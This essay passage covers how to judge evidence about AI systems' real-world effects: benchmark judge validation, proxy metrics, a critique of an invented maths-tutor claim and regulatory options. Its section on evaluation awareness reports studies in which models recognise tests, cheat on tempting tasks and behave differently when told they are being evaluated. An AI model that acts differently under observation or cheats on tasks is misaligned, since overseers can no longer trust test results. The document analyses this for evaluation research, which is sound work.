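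The developers of ImpactBench put considerable effort into checking the judge. An external panel gave 297 ratings on 18 metrics, and the majority of the panel agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Two raters can also agree by luck, so the team reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.67, which matches the reported figure. The experts agreed less with one another, scoring between 0.12 and 0.54 depending on the metric, on a similar scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the metrics at the lower end, it isn't clear what the judge should agree with.

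These checks are evidence that the judge recognises behaviour roughly as experts do, but they don't establish whether the behaviour affects people's lives. MIT Media Lab calls the metrics proxies and describes linking them to real outcomes as an essential next step. It also warns that the scores come from stress tests, so they don't measure how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. For example, models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of the relevant evaluations, but a user who wants a recipe may never encounter such encouragement.

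To connect scores with well-being, researchers would first have to check that models which do badly with simulated users also do badly in real conversations. They would then need a trial that randomly assigns people to two versions of the same model that differ in only one behaviour. For example, one version of a maths tutor might give hints and the other complete solutions. If pupils given hints later did better on a test without the tutor, that would support the learning metric. Comparing the ten models that ImpactBench has tested so far would give much weaker evidence, because they differ in many ways at once. With only ten models, even a correlation of 0.6 between scores and well-being would not be statistically significant.

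In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots increased users' attachment but made no difference to their emotional health. Those chatbots would probably score badly on metrics for emotional dependence. A low score might therefore predict attachment correctly but be a poor guide to emotional health, at least over four weeks.

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported ImpactBench, and Google sells AI models, so a reader should ask whether Google.org had any say in the choice of metrics or models. The funding is no reason to dismiss the results, especially since anyone can read the transcripts and the judge's reasons for a score.

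### When a model recognises the test

A test before release may also be a poor guide to later behaviour because the model recognises that it is a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. However, a model can consider this possibility without changing its behaviour.

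In its own audit, Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that evaluation awareness had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how the behaviour changed. A regulator needs that estimate because the test results are too good if awareness makes a model more careful, and may be too bad if it makes the model treat the task as a game.

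Both directions seem possible. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

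peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a model became better behaved. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version (57% to 53%). The result is tentative and comes from one task. It may also conflict less with OpenAI's than it seems, because the line gave away what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark.

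These experiments concern cheating and safety rules, but the problem could also affect tests of how a model treats people. The simulated users in ImpactBench make typing errors to look authentic, and nobody knows how many of the models mistook them for real users. A reader can ask whether the developer has compared the test results with similar conversations from real use. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adding monitoring and simulated deployment to its fixed tests.

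Much simpler software can also do well in a test and badly afterwards. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital buying such a tool would have needed results from other hospitals, not more detail about the internal test.

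### One summary, claim by claim

An invented company that sells an AI maths tutor sends this summary to schools:

> We randomly assigned 400 pupils at four schools to use our tutor or do their usual homework for six weeks. Afterwards, 195 pupils from each group took a maths test without the tutor. Those who had used it scored 0.30 standard deviations higher, so it brings lasting gains. No user became dependent on it, and it had no ill effects on the schools. In simulated conversations it encouraged independent thinking 88% of the time, which makes children more independent. Our tutor helps every child to fulfil their potential.

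A claim is *supported* if the evidence would probably have looked different had the claim been false. It is *unsupported* if somebody could test it but the company hasn't done so adequately. It is *untestable* if no possible result would count against it.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users scored higher after six weeks | Supported | Chance formed the groups, few pupils dropped out, and nobody had the tutor during the test. The plausible range is wide, at about 0.10 to 0.50 |
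| The gains last | Unsupported | Nobody tested the pupils again later |
| No user became dependent | Unsupported | A clean result among 200 users is compatible with a rate of 1.5%, and the company doesn't explain how it measured dependence |
| The schools suffered no ill effects | Unsupported | Both groups attended the same schools, so comparing them would not reveal a harm to everyone there |
| The tutor encouraged independent thinking in 88% of simulated conversations | Supported, if outsiders can check the transcripts | The claim goes no further than the simulation |
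| The tutor makes children more independent | Unsupported | The company measured the tutor's behaviour, not the children's |
| The tutor helps every child to fulfil their potential | Untestable | Nobody can observe a child's potential, so any result would fit |

The number of pupils who took the test matters because absences can change a group's average. If the weakest tenth of the tutor group had given up and missed the test, the group's average would have risen by about 0.2 standard deviations, two thirds of the reported gain, even if no one had learned anything.

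A school should also ask the company what result would have kept the tutor off the market, and which other outcomes it measured. These answers matter more because the company ran its own trial, though that doesn't make the 0.30 result wrong. The result deserves more trust if the company can show a dated plan that names the maths test as the main outcome.

An unsupported claim may still be true. The company could test it by retesting the pupils after the summer holidays, or by comparing whole schools with and without the tutor. It could also drop the claim, which would require no further testing. Reviewers should consider these options before they demand a year-long trial for every claim. A company that claims only a gain after six weeks has already done most of the work needed to support that claim.

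### What to do when no adequate method exists

For some claims, no one has an adequate test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing downstream impacts as a problem that researchers need to work on. Regulators have to make decisions about systems in the meantime, and there are three main positions on how they should do so.

The best argument for delaying the release is that waiting keeps more options open. An office that postpones its software can still adopt it next year, but it can't easily go back once it has dismissed its experienced caseworkers. While the effects are unknown, delay also burdens the company that wants to sell the product instead of the people it might harm, which fits a safety-first policy. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a related point about regulation. Amodei, who runs Anthropic,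 wants transparency laws first, so that the evidence they produce can guide stricter rules later. The article argues that this is too slow if, as he estimates, powerful AI is only one or two years away.

Waiting can also harm people, such as patients whose polyps doctors would have missed without AI. Waiting by itself produces no evidence, least of all about effects that appear only once AI is widely used. A regulator who orders a delay should therefore be able to name the study that will take place during it.

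Others would allow the system under conditions and with an end date. The benefits office might get permission to use its software for 12 months in half of its districts. The permission would then expire unless the office could show that applications from eligible people had not fallen in those districts. This approach is attractive because real use supplies the missing evidence, and the office loses its permission if it fails to collect any. Without an end date, the software would stay in place until somebody proved it harmful, which may never happen if nobody is measuring its effects.

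An end date may become a formality. After a year the office may depend on the software, and an official choosing between renewing the permission and stopping payments will renew it. The end date is credible only if the office keeps enough trained staff to work without the software. Twelve months may also be too short for the effects that worry people most to appear.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on society's capacity to adapt. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo should not become a goal in itself, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are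 safer than human drivers.

Their position is strongest on unforeseen effects. A regulator can't attach a condition about an effect nobody has thought of, but a claimant who can get a wrong decision reversed within a week has some protection, whatever caused the error. Resilience also helps against systems that no regulator can restrict. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so pupils at a school that refuses an AI tutor will still have chatbots on their phones.

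Critics can reply that adaptation takes years and that the people who suffer in the meantime are often those least able to adapt. A company could also use the argument to justify leaving the public to deal with the harm from its mistakes. Resilience is at least as hard to measure as the effects it should protect against, so a government could declare its society resilient without any test that could show otherwise.

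The choice between delay and conditional permission should depend on whether the harm could be reversed and whether those affected can refuse the system. The school can withdraw its tutor at the end of term, and parents can object, so conditions and an end date are reasonable. The case for delay is much stronger for software that helps decide asylum claims, because an applicant can't choose another authority and a wrong refusal may send them back to danger. A faster appeals system would help in either case, but it would have to be working before the first decision, and the authority that buys the software may have no power to create one.
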